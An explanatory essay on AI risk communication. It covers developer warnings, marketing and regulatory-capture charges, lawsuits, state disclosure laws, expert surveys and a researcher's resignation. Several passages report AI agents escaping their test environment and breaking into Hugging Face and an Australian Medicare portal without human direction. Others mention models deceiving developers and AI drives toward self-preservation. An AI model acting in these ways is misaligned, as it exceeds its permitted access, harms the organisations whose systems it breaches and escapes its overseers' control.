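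AI developers' advertisements leave out the danger, although the chief executives of both OpenAI and Anthropic have mentioned extinction. OpenAI's first Super Bowl commercial, in 2025, placed ChatGPT in a line of great inventions that began with fire. Anthropic's, a year later, made fun of chatbots that carry advertising.

### Is the warning a sales pitch?

Naureckas (2026), of the media watchdog FAIR, asks why people who say AI might destroy humanity keep building it, and points to marketing as an answer. Most customers and investors cannot judge how capable a new model is. If its maker says it could bring down the banking system, they may conclude that it must also be very good at ordinary work. Nobody can yet disprove a warning about the future, and journalists will report it for free.

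The computer scientist Cal Newport calls AI developers' gloomy talk about their technology "doom trolling". In *Dear AI Companies*, he argues that this talk is a choice, because a company can build very useful products with the technology without any fear of ending the world. He wants developers to behave like other consumer companies by explaining the benefits of their tools and justifying the costs.

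If warnings are mainly marketing, they should be strongest when a company has something to sell and fade once they start to cost it money.

The Mythos launch fits the first prediction well. Anthropic began selling a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the general public on 9 June, about two months after holding Mythos back, though with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Likewise, in 2019 OpenAI, where Amodei then worked, held back a text generator called GPT-2 for fear of misuse and released it in full nine months later. But the claim about Mythos had substance. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but a less clear practical gain in finding new ones.

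The timing of other warnings does not fit well with a sales motive. Altman called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in 2015, according to Platformer. OpenAI was not founded until that December and had no product to sell for years afterwards.

Developers also kept warning about AI risk after the warnings became bad for business. In June the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic after a dispute over the safety of its models. The controls led to the takedown of Fable and Mythos, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*. That month the newsletter The State of AI claimed, in *AI Companies Spent Three Years Selling Fear* (2026), that bankers wanted developers to tone down their warnings before selling shares to the public. If so, the bankers failed, because the warnings intensified in September.

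Some of the sacrifices that executives announced were smaller than they sounded. On the day he endorsed Amodei's essay, Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because of its safety work. But International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* reported that his finance chief had told staff a month earlier that a listing could come as early as 2027, so he may not have given up much. OpenAI's pause in training is better evidence of a real sacrifice, because time is the most valuable thing a developer can give up in a race. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Dupré, 2026) reported in August that the company was slowing the development and release of new models over security concerns. Later, after Florida asked a judge to restrain the company, a spokesperson said it had stopped training its most capable models until it had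 more safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. However, outsiders could not see how long the pause lasted or which models it covered.

None of this rules out a subtler version of the charge. Quartz described Amodei's January essay as partly a "positioning statement". Anthropic sells heavily to businesses, which want a dependable supplier, and worrying in public makes it look more responsible than its competitors. This is probably true, but it doesn't show whether the warnings are sincere, because an honest warning would bring the same benefit.

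Commercial pressure can also make a warning too mild. An executive who thought his product should not exist could hardly say so and keep his investors. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the danger is greater than Amodei admits. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, his response to the January essay, he accuses Amodei of seeking a sensible-looking middle ground and dismissing people who speak more plainly.

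Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, suspects a different motive: distraction. In 1953, American cigarette companies responded to the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies are doing something new by flooding the public with possible future risks. This would keep lawmakers busy with extinction, so that they neglect the harms AI does now. If that was the plan, it has not worked very well. By November 2026, after years of talk about the end of the world, Florida and eight other states had sued OpenAI over harm to users, including teenagers.

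### Are they asking for rules that hurt rivals?

The other common charge is regulatory capture, meaning that an industry gets control of the rules meant to restrain it. In *Selling You The End Of The World*, Bode says he thinks executives want to scare lawmakers into passing rules the companies get to write. Large developers can afford the lawyers and testers that such rules require, but small ones may not be able to. David Sacks made the same accusation in September, when he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, everyone would know it was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

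If he is right, the companies that warn about AI risk can be expected to support rules that fall hardest on smaller competitors and on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Strict safety rules threaten open-weight models more than models that customers reach through a company's own computers, because a developer cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it. In August, 32 companies and organisations, including OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, had signed a letter against restricting open-weight models, and Google then added its name. Anthropic was the only major developer that neither signed nor supported the letter, according to News Anyway's *Sam Altman warns against AI power concentration, but leads a closed-model giant* (2026). Anthropic had also spent more on lobbying the federal government in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

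The charge therefore fits Anthropic better than OpenAI, which warned about AI and still opposed limits that would have hurt its open-weight rivals. But a company that sincerely believed open-weight models were dangerous would not have signed the letter either.

The safety laws that Anthropic helped to pass in California, New York and Illinois are a better test of whether it seeks regulatory capture. The main duties in the California and New York laws apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so they spare the start-ups that a capture scheme would aim to harm. Amodei's June proposal would require outside testing of any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, including Anthropic's own. The proposal would still help Anthropic if a smaller rival crossed that threshold, and Anthropic would know the rules well because it had drafted them. The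 company seems to want regulation it can accept, which falls short of fraud but gives lawmakers a good reason to get their drafting advice elsewhere.

Reassurance also serves the people who offer it. In his manifesto, Zuckerberg opposed any policy that would delay American models by even a month, a position that would suit a company trying to catch up. A critic told Chan and Ortutay (2026) that only Meta would benefit if everyone used AI systems it designed, even if they were free to download. Executives on several sides also fund political groups that argue their case.

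### Warnings as evidence in court

Someone who sues an AI company for causing harm can also use the company's public warnings as evidence that its leaders knew about the danger and went ahead anyway.

People suing OpenAI have quoted Altman's warnings about AI against the company. At a conference in 2015 he said that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", and added that there would be great companies in the meantime. Plaintiffs in a class action over OpenAI's use of personal data quoted the remark in June 2023, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI sued over data collection practices*. Two years later a resident of Hawaii sued to keep ChatGPT out of the state until OpenAI could show that it was safe. He quoted the remark too, in Today Headline's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, though he conceded that Altman was probably joking. OpenAI, whose chief executive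 had been telling the public that the danger was serious, replied that regulating AI was a political question for Congress and the president, not the court.

The largest case of this kind began on 12 November 2026, when Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX in San Francisco. They asked the court to forbid the companies to develop or release anything more capable than their best current models. Their complaint relies on a California law against unfair business practices and draws heavily on executives' past statements. According to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, Amodei had put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at one in four, and Musk had talked of "civilization destruction". The complaint also included Altman's old remark, which CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers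 can't control their own tech* quoted without the second half that makes it sound like a joke.

The complaint also cites a document that Anthropic had filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission two days earlier. According to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026), Anthropic warned in the filing that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. It would be strange to call that warning marketing, but such filings are not neutral either. Investors can sue a company for leaving out a risk, so its lawyers tend to include every risk they can think of.

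In Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI*, Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey who filed the case, said that the companies must "match their rhetoric with action". Many members of the public feel the same way. They hear developers say that AI might kill everyone, see them sell the next model, and conclude that they cannot have meant it.

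Companies can also get into trouble for promising to act. In September, chatbot subscribers brought an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division. According to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the subscribers claimed that the four had coordinated to slow AI development, which could harm people who pay for AI. Their evidence included public support for a slowdown from the companies' leaders. Meta, whose chief executive had distanced himself from the others, was not a defendant. But Meta was a defendant in the November suit, so reassuring the public is only a partial defence.

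These cases are strong evidence that warnings can hurt the companies whose executives give them. They are weaker evidence that the executives are sincere, since they may not have expected these consequences when they began. But the companies' lawyers have known since at least 2023 that plaintiffs would quote such remarks, and Amodei gave his one-in-four estimate two years later.

### What OpenAI disclosed, and when

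It is easier for AI developers to warn about future risks in general than to admit a specific recent problem, as OpenAI's handling of its agents in 2026 shows.

OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in quickly. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face on 20 July and told the public on 21 July. In a full technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and pointed to "dangerous actions that no human directed".

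That wording is accurate, but it makes OpenAI sound like a bystander. The same report contained a more embarrassing fact, which Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, put at the top of her story. OpenAI had seen models escaping from their test environment in late May and had let the evaluation continue. A reader who came across only the phrase "warning shot" would learn that AI is dangerous, and could easily miss that the company had already had a warning. (California law does not accept the bystander's defence. A developer there cannot escape liability by arguing that its AI caused the harm on its own.)

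OpenAI was much slower with other cases. By 16 October it had disclosed 19 incidents of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In one, an agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, in June, but the Australian government did not hear about it until September. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

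How badly this reflects on OpenAI depends on when its staff found out. If they knew in June, they went three months without telling a government about an intrusion into its systems. If they found it only when they reviewed old records after July, they were not watching their agents closely enough. Either way, Altman was warning the public about AI in general before the full list of incidents was out. Allen (2026), in *Axios interview*, reported at the start of September that Altman and other leading figures expected more ominous AI behaviour within weeks or months.

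OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the cases, since the November complaint uses the Hugging Face incident against it. The trouble with voluntary disclosure is that a company that publishes its failures gives material to plaintiffs, journalists and competitors, and looks less safe than one that hides them.

### What three states make developers publish

A legal duty to disclose removes some of that disadvantage, because it applies to the secretive company too. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) outlines what developers might disclose and to whom. They would give governments the details of their models and current training. They would share test results and reports of accidents and near misses more widely, with other developers and independent experts, but a developer would receive this information only if it also contributed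 its own. The public is not among the recipients. There are good reasons to keep instructions for a cyber attack from the public, but leaving the public out means people must rely on officials and experts to tell them what matters.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of its risk assessment and say how far outsiders took part in the assessment. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if lives are in immediate danger. The law also forbids materially false or misleading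 statements about catastrophic risk and protects certain employees who report dangers.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the state's financial regulator. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect the same day. From 2028 it will also require large developers to have an independent audit every year, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

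California keeps incident reports confidential and will publish only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027. Developers may black out parts of their published documents to protect trade secrets or security. They also write their own frameworks, so a company with low standards can comply by describing those standards accurately.

The definition of an incident is also narrow. California's list covers deaths and injuries, catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developer in ways that greatly increase the risk of a catastrophe. The Medicare breach had minor effects, so it probably would not have qualified. Even if it had, SB 53 would have required OpenAI to tell an emergency office in California, but not the Australians. The laws also barely cover fraud, lost jobs or chatbots that harm teenagers, which are the dangers most people are likely to face.

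Public reporting also has a gap for models that a company uses only internally. OpenAI traced most of the Hugging Face attack to a research model that it had never released. California requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a model, but assessments of the risks from internal use go to the state. Constantin reports that Europe's rules may not cover the research model either.

Amodei, who had campaigned for all three laws, wrote in June that transparency was no longer enough. In September he promised that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work in its offices, with desks, badges, company laptops and about as much access as its own risk teams have. Altman said OpenAI would do the same. These promises nearly pass Lippmann's test of who will submit to an outside inquiry. They will be worth most if someone other than the companies chooses the evaluators, and if the evaluators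 can publish their findings without the companies' permission.

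## Researchers and departing employees as public messengers

Until outside evaluators can publish what they find, the public has to rely on other people who understand advanced AI and do not sell it, mainly academic researchers and employees who have quit AI developers. The former employees' inside knowledge starts to go out of date once they leave.

### Advocates and honest brokers

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke described four roles a scientist can take in public. A pure scientist publishes research and takes no interest in how anyone uses it. A science arbiter answers factual questions from people who have a decision to make. An issue advocate argues for one course of action. An honest broker sets out the whole range of options, including those she dislikes, and leaves the choice to others.

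Suppose a senator asks what to do about AI agents that break into computers. An advocate might tell him to ban the training of larger models. An honest broker would describe a ban, licences, compulsory insurance, better computer security and doing nothing, and explain what each would cost and who would pay.

Pielke thought all four roles were respectable. He objected to stealth advocacy, in which a scientist pushes a policy while claiming only to report the science. He also doubted that one person could often be an honest broker and thought a committee with varied views had a better chance.

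The right role for an expert depends on how far people already agree about what they want. If a tornado is coming, everyone in the building wants to survive, so an expert who tells them its path has nearly settled what to do. Abortion is different, because no fact about biology will make the two sides want the same thing. Voice-cloning fraud resembles the tornado. Slowing down AI is closer to abortion, since people who agree on the facts still disagree about how much growth or military advantage to give up for safety.

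Many scientists fear that the public will trust them less if they engage in advocacy. In 2017 John Kotcher and colleagues tested this on 1,235 American adults, who each read about a fictional climate scientist and one of six statements by him. Some statements only gave information, while others called for action or for a specific policy. People found him highly credible after five of the six statements, including one asking for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. They found him less credible only when he called for more nuclear power stations. Trust in climate scientists as a group did not differ significantly across the six statements.

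A follow-up by Lindsey Beall and colleagues, also from 2017, covered flu, marijuana and severe weather as well as climate change. Proposing a solution sometimes raised the scientist's credibility and in one case lowered it. The effect depended greatly on whether people thought he wanted to serve the public.

Taking a party's side is riskier. The journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020, and Floyd Zhang later showed the endorsement to some of the roughly 4,000 people in an experiment. Trump supporters who saw it trusted *Nature* much less and asked for less of its information about Covid-19. The endorsement had little effect on Biden supporters.

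An AI researcher can therefore probably warn people and ask for safety tests without losing much trust. A call for a ban is more likely to divide the audience, as the nuclear statement did. But nobody accused the invented climate scientist of being part of a conspiracy, as President Trump did with people who warned about AI in September.

### Twenty-two words and thirty words

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who had left Google that month to speak freely.

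They could all sign because the sentence was only 22 words long. Someone who put the risk at 1% and someone who put it at 50% could both agree with it, and so could a chief executive who meant to keep building and a critic who wanted him to stop. The list of names was good evidence that serious people did not consider the idea absurd, but it gave no information about how likely extinction was or what to do about it.

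Salon (2023) complained that many media reports had turned the statement into news that experts now believed AI could lead to human extinction, as a CNN article put it. The paraphrase is not false, since asking the world to reduce a risk implies that the risk exists, but "experts" without "some" suggests that the whole profession agrees.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement of about thirty words calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Hinton signed again, as did Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer, but the heads of the leading developers did not. The signatories also included Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. Famous signatories bring a statement more attention and show that people with little else in common support it, but a signature from someone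 with no expertise in machine learning is not evidence about the technology.

Employees have also used joint statements. In July 2026, more than 1,100 people at the leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's founders, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). Signing together is safer than speaking alone because a company can't easily punish so many of its staff.

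### The International AI Safety Report

A synthesis report, by contrast, gives its writers room to explain where they disagree. One example is the International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned after the AI summit it hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Bengio chairs the project, and about thirty countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD nominated its advisory panel. The second full edition, by more than 100 experts, came out in February 2026.

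The panel comments on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decide what goes in. By contrast, governments have to approve the summaries of the UN's climate reports line by line. The writers review the evidence on what AI can do, what could go wrong and which safeguards exist, but they do not recommend policies, so they are mostly science arbiters in Pielke's terms.

Where experts disagree, the writers describe the positions. In the first edition, from January 2025, they wrote that some experts consider loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and others think it fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. This is much more informative than a statement everybody can sign, though readers still can't tell how many experts hold each view.

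The report is also slow and long. The February edition came out five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and few members of the public will read more than 200 pages to find out what experts think. Britain's AI Security Institute runs the secretariat from inside a department that promotes AI, so the writers' control over the text matters. Bengio signed the call for a ban while chairing a report that makes no recommendations. He did so openly, so this was not stealth advocacy, but it gives sceptics a reason to check how the report describes their views.

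### A survey of 111 experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people who work on AI or study it. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, and about a tenth replied. Most of those he contacted had written papers for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He also wrote to about 100 doctoral students and to fellows of an AI safety programme in Cambridge. People counted as experts if they had at least a year of professional experience or graduate-level coursework in machine learning.

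The answers fell into two clusters. One group regarded AI as a controllable tool. They tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off an AI that misbehaves, and that others exaggerate the risk of catastrophe. They also wanted advanced AI sooner. The other group saw AI as a potentially uncontrollable agent and expected sufficiently advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

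In the survey's best-known finding, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (the paper's table has 77%). But 43% of the same people thought that catastrophic risks were generally overstated, and 42% thought AI better than the best human scientists was too far away to be worth worrying about. At least a fifth of them must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned and that the risks were overstated. The two views are compatible, since a person can think that experts should be concerned about a risk and that other people exaggerate it.

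The other well-known finding concerns instrumental convergence, the idea that staying switched on and gaining resources would help an AI system achieve almost any goal. Only 21% of respondents knew this idea well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, which overstates how unfamiliar the idea was.

Field suspects that some experts are sceptical because they have not read the research on AI safety. People who were familiar with instrumental convergence were a little less likely to call the risks overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer. Worry about AI could also lead to familiarity, since people who already worry have more reason to read about its dangers.

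Field tested this by having each participant read one of four short passages, three with warnings about technology and one ordinary news story about AI. None of the passages clearly changed participants' minds. That counts slightly against his explanation, but only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per passage, and only a large effect would have shown up in such small groups.

The sample is too small to establish what AI experts believe, and people interested in the subject were probably more willing to reply. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, and most of those came from the Cambridge programme that funded the study. The survey also predates the agent break-ins of 2026, so some respondents may now answer differently about switching AI off.

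### What "experts warn" can mean

Individual estimates are further apart than the two clusters suggest. Field cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, who put it at effectively zero. He also cites a much larger survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which about 40% of several thousand machine-learning authors gave catastrophic outcomes more than a 10% chance.

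Campaigners sometimes illustrate such figures by saying that nobody would board a plane if 40% of its engineers gave it a one-in-ten chance of crashing. The comparison makes the AI forecasts seem more reliable than they are, because engineers have records of past crashes to work from. But people can take precautions before experts agree.

Nobody is an expert on human extinction, and knowing how to train a model does not make someone good at predicting society. The essay *Red teaming existential risk from AI* cites Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting for the claim that specialists consistently overestimate the dangers in their own field. In a 2022 tournament run by Tetlock and colleagues, AI specialists gave a median estimate of 3% for extinction from AI by 2100, while superforecasters, people with outstanding records on other questions, gave 0.38%. This gap fits the claim but does not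 show which group was right. When the organisers later checked the short-term questions, they found that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more.

The phrase "experts warn" is fair if it means that a substantial number of informed people think a catastrophe is possible and worth preventing, but not if readers will take it to mean that researchers have measured the danger. A journalist could write that many AI researchers see a real chance of catastrophe and many others think the danger is exaggerated. That headline would be less dramatic, but most of Field's respondents would recognise their views in it.

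### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

A departing employee can describe what colleagues say in private, which no survey captures well. But until 2024, OpenAI asked people who left to sign an agreement never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting there, refused to sign. OpenAI dropped the agreements after the news site Vox revealed them.

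Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced his resignation from Anthropic in seven posts on X on Tuesday 8 September 2026. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives toned this down in public, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026).

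He argued that the companies' safety work could not withstand the pressure of the race, according to Stanciuc's (2026) summary in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, but he did not claim that the work was fake. He told *The Wall Street Journal* that Anthropic's efforts were sincere, but that no company could safely build AI more capable than people without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. He also thought things could be out of control by the end of 2027, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*.

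Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science research (making AI systems do what people intend), replied within hours. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe and was not clearly on track to find one. Two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also backed Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate". The company's official statement to CBS mentioned only its strong safeguards, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026).

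Coxon gave interviews immediately. On Fox News on 9 September, Bret Baier asked him whether he had worked with any third parties on going public, and Coxon replied, "Not at all." He told CBS News that AI development "doesn't look that different" from *Terminator* (*Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"*, 2026).

By 13 September his first post had 169 million views. When Jan Leike quit OpenAI in May 2024 with a similar complaint, his post got about 6 million, and Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 got about 1 million. Paddo thinks the replies made the difference, because senior colleagues had never before confirmed such a warning in public. Lichtenberg gives more weight to timing, because Americans had turned against data centres earlier in the year and were ready to listen. He adds that attention attracts more attention,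 since people find a claim more plausible the more often they see it. All three explanations are believable, and we can't tell from one event which mattered most. View counts also don't measure how many people believed the post.

Dario Amodei published his call for a slowdown on 12 September and told CNN the next day that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". They agreed more about the danger than about the remedy. Coxon had written that the world might need a temporary ban on making models more capable, but Amodei's plan, as paddo points out, did not involve halting training.

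Critics began looking into Coxon's background on the first day. Townhall (2026), a conservative site, noted that three well-known AI safety advocates, including Kokotajlo, had reposted his announcement within 15 minutes, and that he had once received a scholarship from a donor who funds AI safety. It claimed he had spent less than two months at Anthropic, while other outlets reported four. *The Wall Street Journal* published its interview with him 18 minutes before his first post, so he must have arranged the interview in advance.

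On 24 September the technology and politics publication Pirate Wires reported that a communications firm, DEY. Ideas + Influence, had been arranging Coxon's interviews. It cited two people familiar with the matter and an email in which the firm tried to book him for an interview on 9 September, the day of his denial. The firm has worked for prominent figures in AI risk, including the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Neither Coxon nor the firm immediately commented, according to Asianet Newsable. In a post about the story, *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public* (2026), Pirate Wires added that one source said the firm had booked another AI safety figure, Nate Soares, in advance for interviews that coincided with Coxon's announcement.

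He continued to speak publicly after the story, testifying before the New York City Council and appearing on *The Daily Show* in October. According to RadarOnline's *'This Is More Sobering Than I Imagined'* (2026), he told Jon Stewart on the show that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, though he thought the race pushed companies to skip oversight.

In November the Stanford political scientist Rob Reich asked Coxon why he had kept his OpenAI shares. "I like money, bro," Coxon replied, and agreed that it was "blood money". NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* also reports that he did not rule out going back and was no longer sure he had been right to leave, since he might have achieved more by staying to do safety research.

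### Was he right, did he mean it, and who helped?

Whether Coxon was accurate, whether he was sincere and whether he was open about who helped him are separate questions. People argued about him as if a publicist's involvement would prove the danger imaginary, or a sincere resignation would prove it real.

Some of what he claimed is well supported. Hubinger, Marks and Benton were in a position to know what people at Anthropic believe, and they had good reasons to keep quiet. They confirmed that some of the people building AI fear it, but they could not confirm that the fear is justified. Hubinger's 10% is a personal judgement, and the four colleagues' views are not independent, because they read the same research and talk to each other every day.

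His harshest claim, that neither company acts responsibly, is harder to assess. OpenAI's record over the summer gives it some support. His later remark to Stewart suggests that his criticism of Anthropic was more about its decision to take part in the race at all than about any particular carelessness. Someone who read only his first post would probably have thought Anthropic had done something worse.

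Coxon was probably sincere. He told Axios that he quit before any of his Anthropic shares had vested, so he could not profit if his warning made the company look powerful (reported in Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*). His OpenAI shares make him look inconsistent, but the slowdown he wants would be more likely to lower their value than raise it. Looking inconsistent can still make a messenger less credible. In a 2016 study by Shahzeen Attari and colleagues, people found a climate researcher less credible if his own carbon footprint was large. Giving the shares away would leave Coxon's critics with one less objection, though it would not make his forecasts more accurate.

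If the Pirate Wires report is right, Coxon should have disclosed that a firm with clients in the AI safety movement was arranging his appearances. There is nothing sinister about using a publicist to book interviews, and a 27-year-old getting calls from the world's press could use one. His case also differs from the British government's hidden campaigns among Muslims, because he spoke under his own name about things he had seen. But he appealed to people partly because he seemed to be an insider with no organisation behind him. Viewers who knew about the firm might have trusted him a little less, and they were entitled to decide that for themselves.

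Coxon's denial may have been honest, since Baier asked about the decision to go public and the firm may have got involved only after the posts took off that night. The claim about Soares's bookings suggests otherwise, but it rests on one anonymous source. Pirate Wires did not show who paid the firm or whether it helped write the posts, and both questions matter more than who phoned the television studios. If Coxon had told Baier that a firm was helping with his interviews, it would hardly have been a story. His denial made it a story and let people who wanted to dismiss the warning do so without discussing it.

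Forlini (2026) complained instead that Coxon had left the public anxious without telling them what to do. Coxon's last two posts, translated in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, did contain suggestions. He wanted companies to agree on the pace of development, and he urged researchers to use the moment to demand different conditions. But these were requests to companies, governments and people who work in AI laboratories, so they gave most people who saw the posts nothing to do.

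### Crying wolf

Some people who take extinction seriously wish the warnings had been quieter. They were already worrying in 2023 about what would happen if scientists and politicians staked their reputations on the danger while AI that could kill everyone was still twenty years away. Five years later, AI would have brought useful products, more fraud and some lost jobs, but not extinction. The warnings would look as silly as the 1970s predictions that the world would soon run out of resources, and nobody would want to hear about the danger again as it approached.

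The usual reply is that if AI keeps getting more capable, people will go on wondering where it leads and won't remember the early warnings as a false alarm. Waiting to warn people would also leave less time for laws, treaties and research, which take years. But progress can also reassure people. If AI grows more capable each year while helping with homework and harming nobody they know, many will see that as evidence against the warnings.

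Research on tornadoes gives this worry some support. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States with more false alarms, presumably because residents had stopped taking shelter. But unlike a tornado warning, which can prove false within the hour, a warning about AI takes years to prove false, and even then people will argue about whether it was.

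The warnings of 2023 have not yet made the public impatient with new ones, though three years is a short time to judge by. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI has barely changed since then, and Coxon reached far more people than employees who resigned earlier. The Hugging Face break-in probably helped, since it gave people a real event to connect with the forecasts.

Probabilities make this harder. If Hubinger's figure is only a little above 10%, then by his own estimate humanity will probably survive the next ten years, and if it does, many people will say he was wrong. He can't prevent that, but he and the journalists who quote him can point it out in advance.

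Warnings that AI "could" kill everyone by some date have a different weakness, which is that they can't be proven false if everyone survives, so the public never learns whether the speaker's judgement was good. Researchers who want people to trust them in 2035 could also make predictions that anyone can check within a year or two, such as whether agents will break out of another company's tests, and publish how many they got right.

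## Paid campaigns for and against AI regulation

For most of the past decade, people who feared extinction from AI made little effort to reach the public. Wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take the danger seriously, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. The money helped people who shared the concern get jobs at AI developers, universities, think tanks and the federal government. By 2026, safety groups were sponsoring YouTube videos, and a group with ties to AI investors was paying lifestyle influencers to praise American AI on Instagram.

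### Experts or everyone?

The case for talking mainly to experts and officials is that only a few thousand people build advanced AI and write the rules for it. They can follow a long argument, and they can discuss it privately without taking sides in public. But by early 2025 some people in the field thought this approach could achieve little more. *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, an online essay, argued that AI researchers had already made up their minds and that the new Trump administration would not listen.

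The essay drew on research into changing public opinion, which found that attempts to give people new beliefs work best the first time and work badly on people who already know the subject well. Most of the public had never heard the argument about extinction, and many people thought programmers wrote every line of a chatbot by hand. If these people became worried, politicians would have a reason to act.

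By the same logic, a bad first impression does lasting damage. The essay criticised the campaign group PauseAI for protesting too early, because many people would first hear about the danger from "those crazy fringe protestors". PauseAI's defenders replied that big protests grow out of small ones, though one acknowledged that attendance in San Francisco had stayed at 25 to 40.

Other readers doubted that experts had stopped listening. One pointed out that AI researchers revise their views all the time with new evidence. In July 2026, 1,100 AI company employees asked for tools to slow development, which suggests that insiders were still worth talking to. Another reader warned that many workers know AI as a tool that doesn't work and that their boss forces on them. These workers dislike AI, but anyone who tells them it is improving quickly sounds like their boss.

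ControlAI, a British nonprofit that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, began approaching British lawmakers in December 2024, with about three staff and no contacts in Parliament. By May 2026, 125 members of Parliament and the devolved legislatures had signed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lgonza and a co-author report that about half of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting.

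They compare this with eight other British campaigns. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, took five and a half years to win over 246 lawmakers. Greenpeace collected 223,737 pledges from voters before the 2024 election, but its supporters sent only 10,315 emails to candidates.

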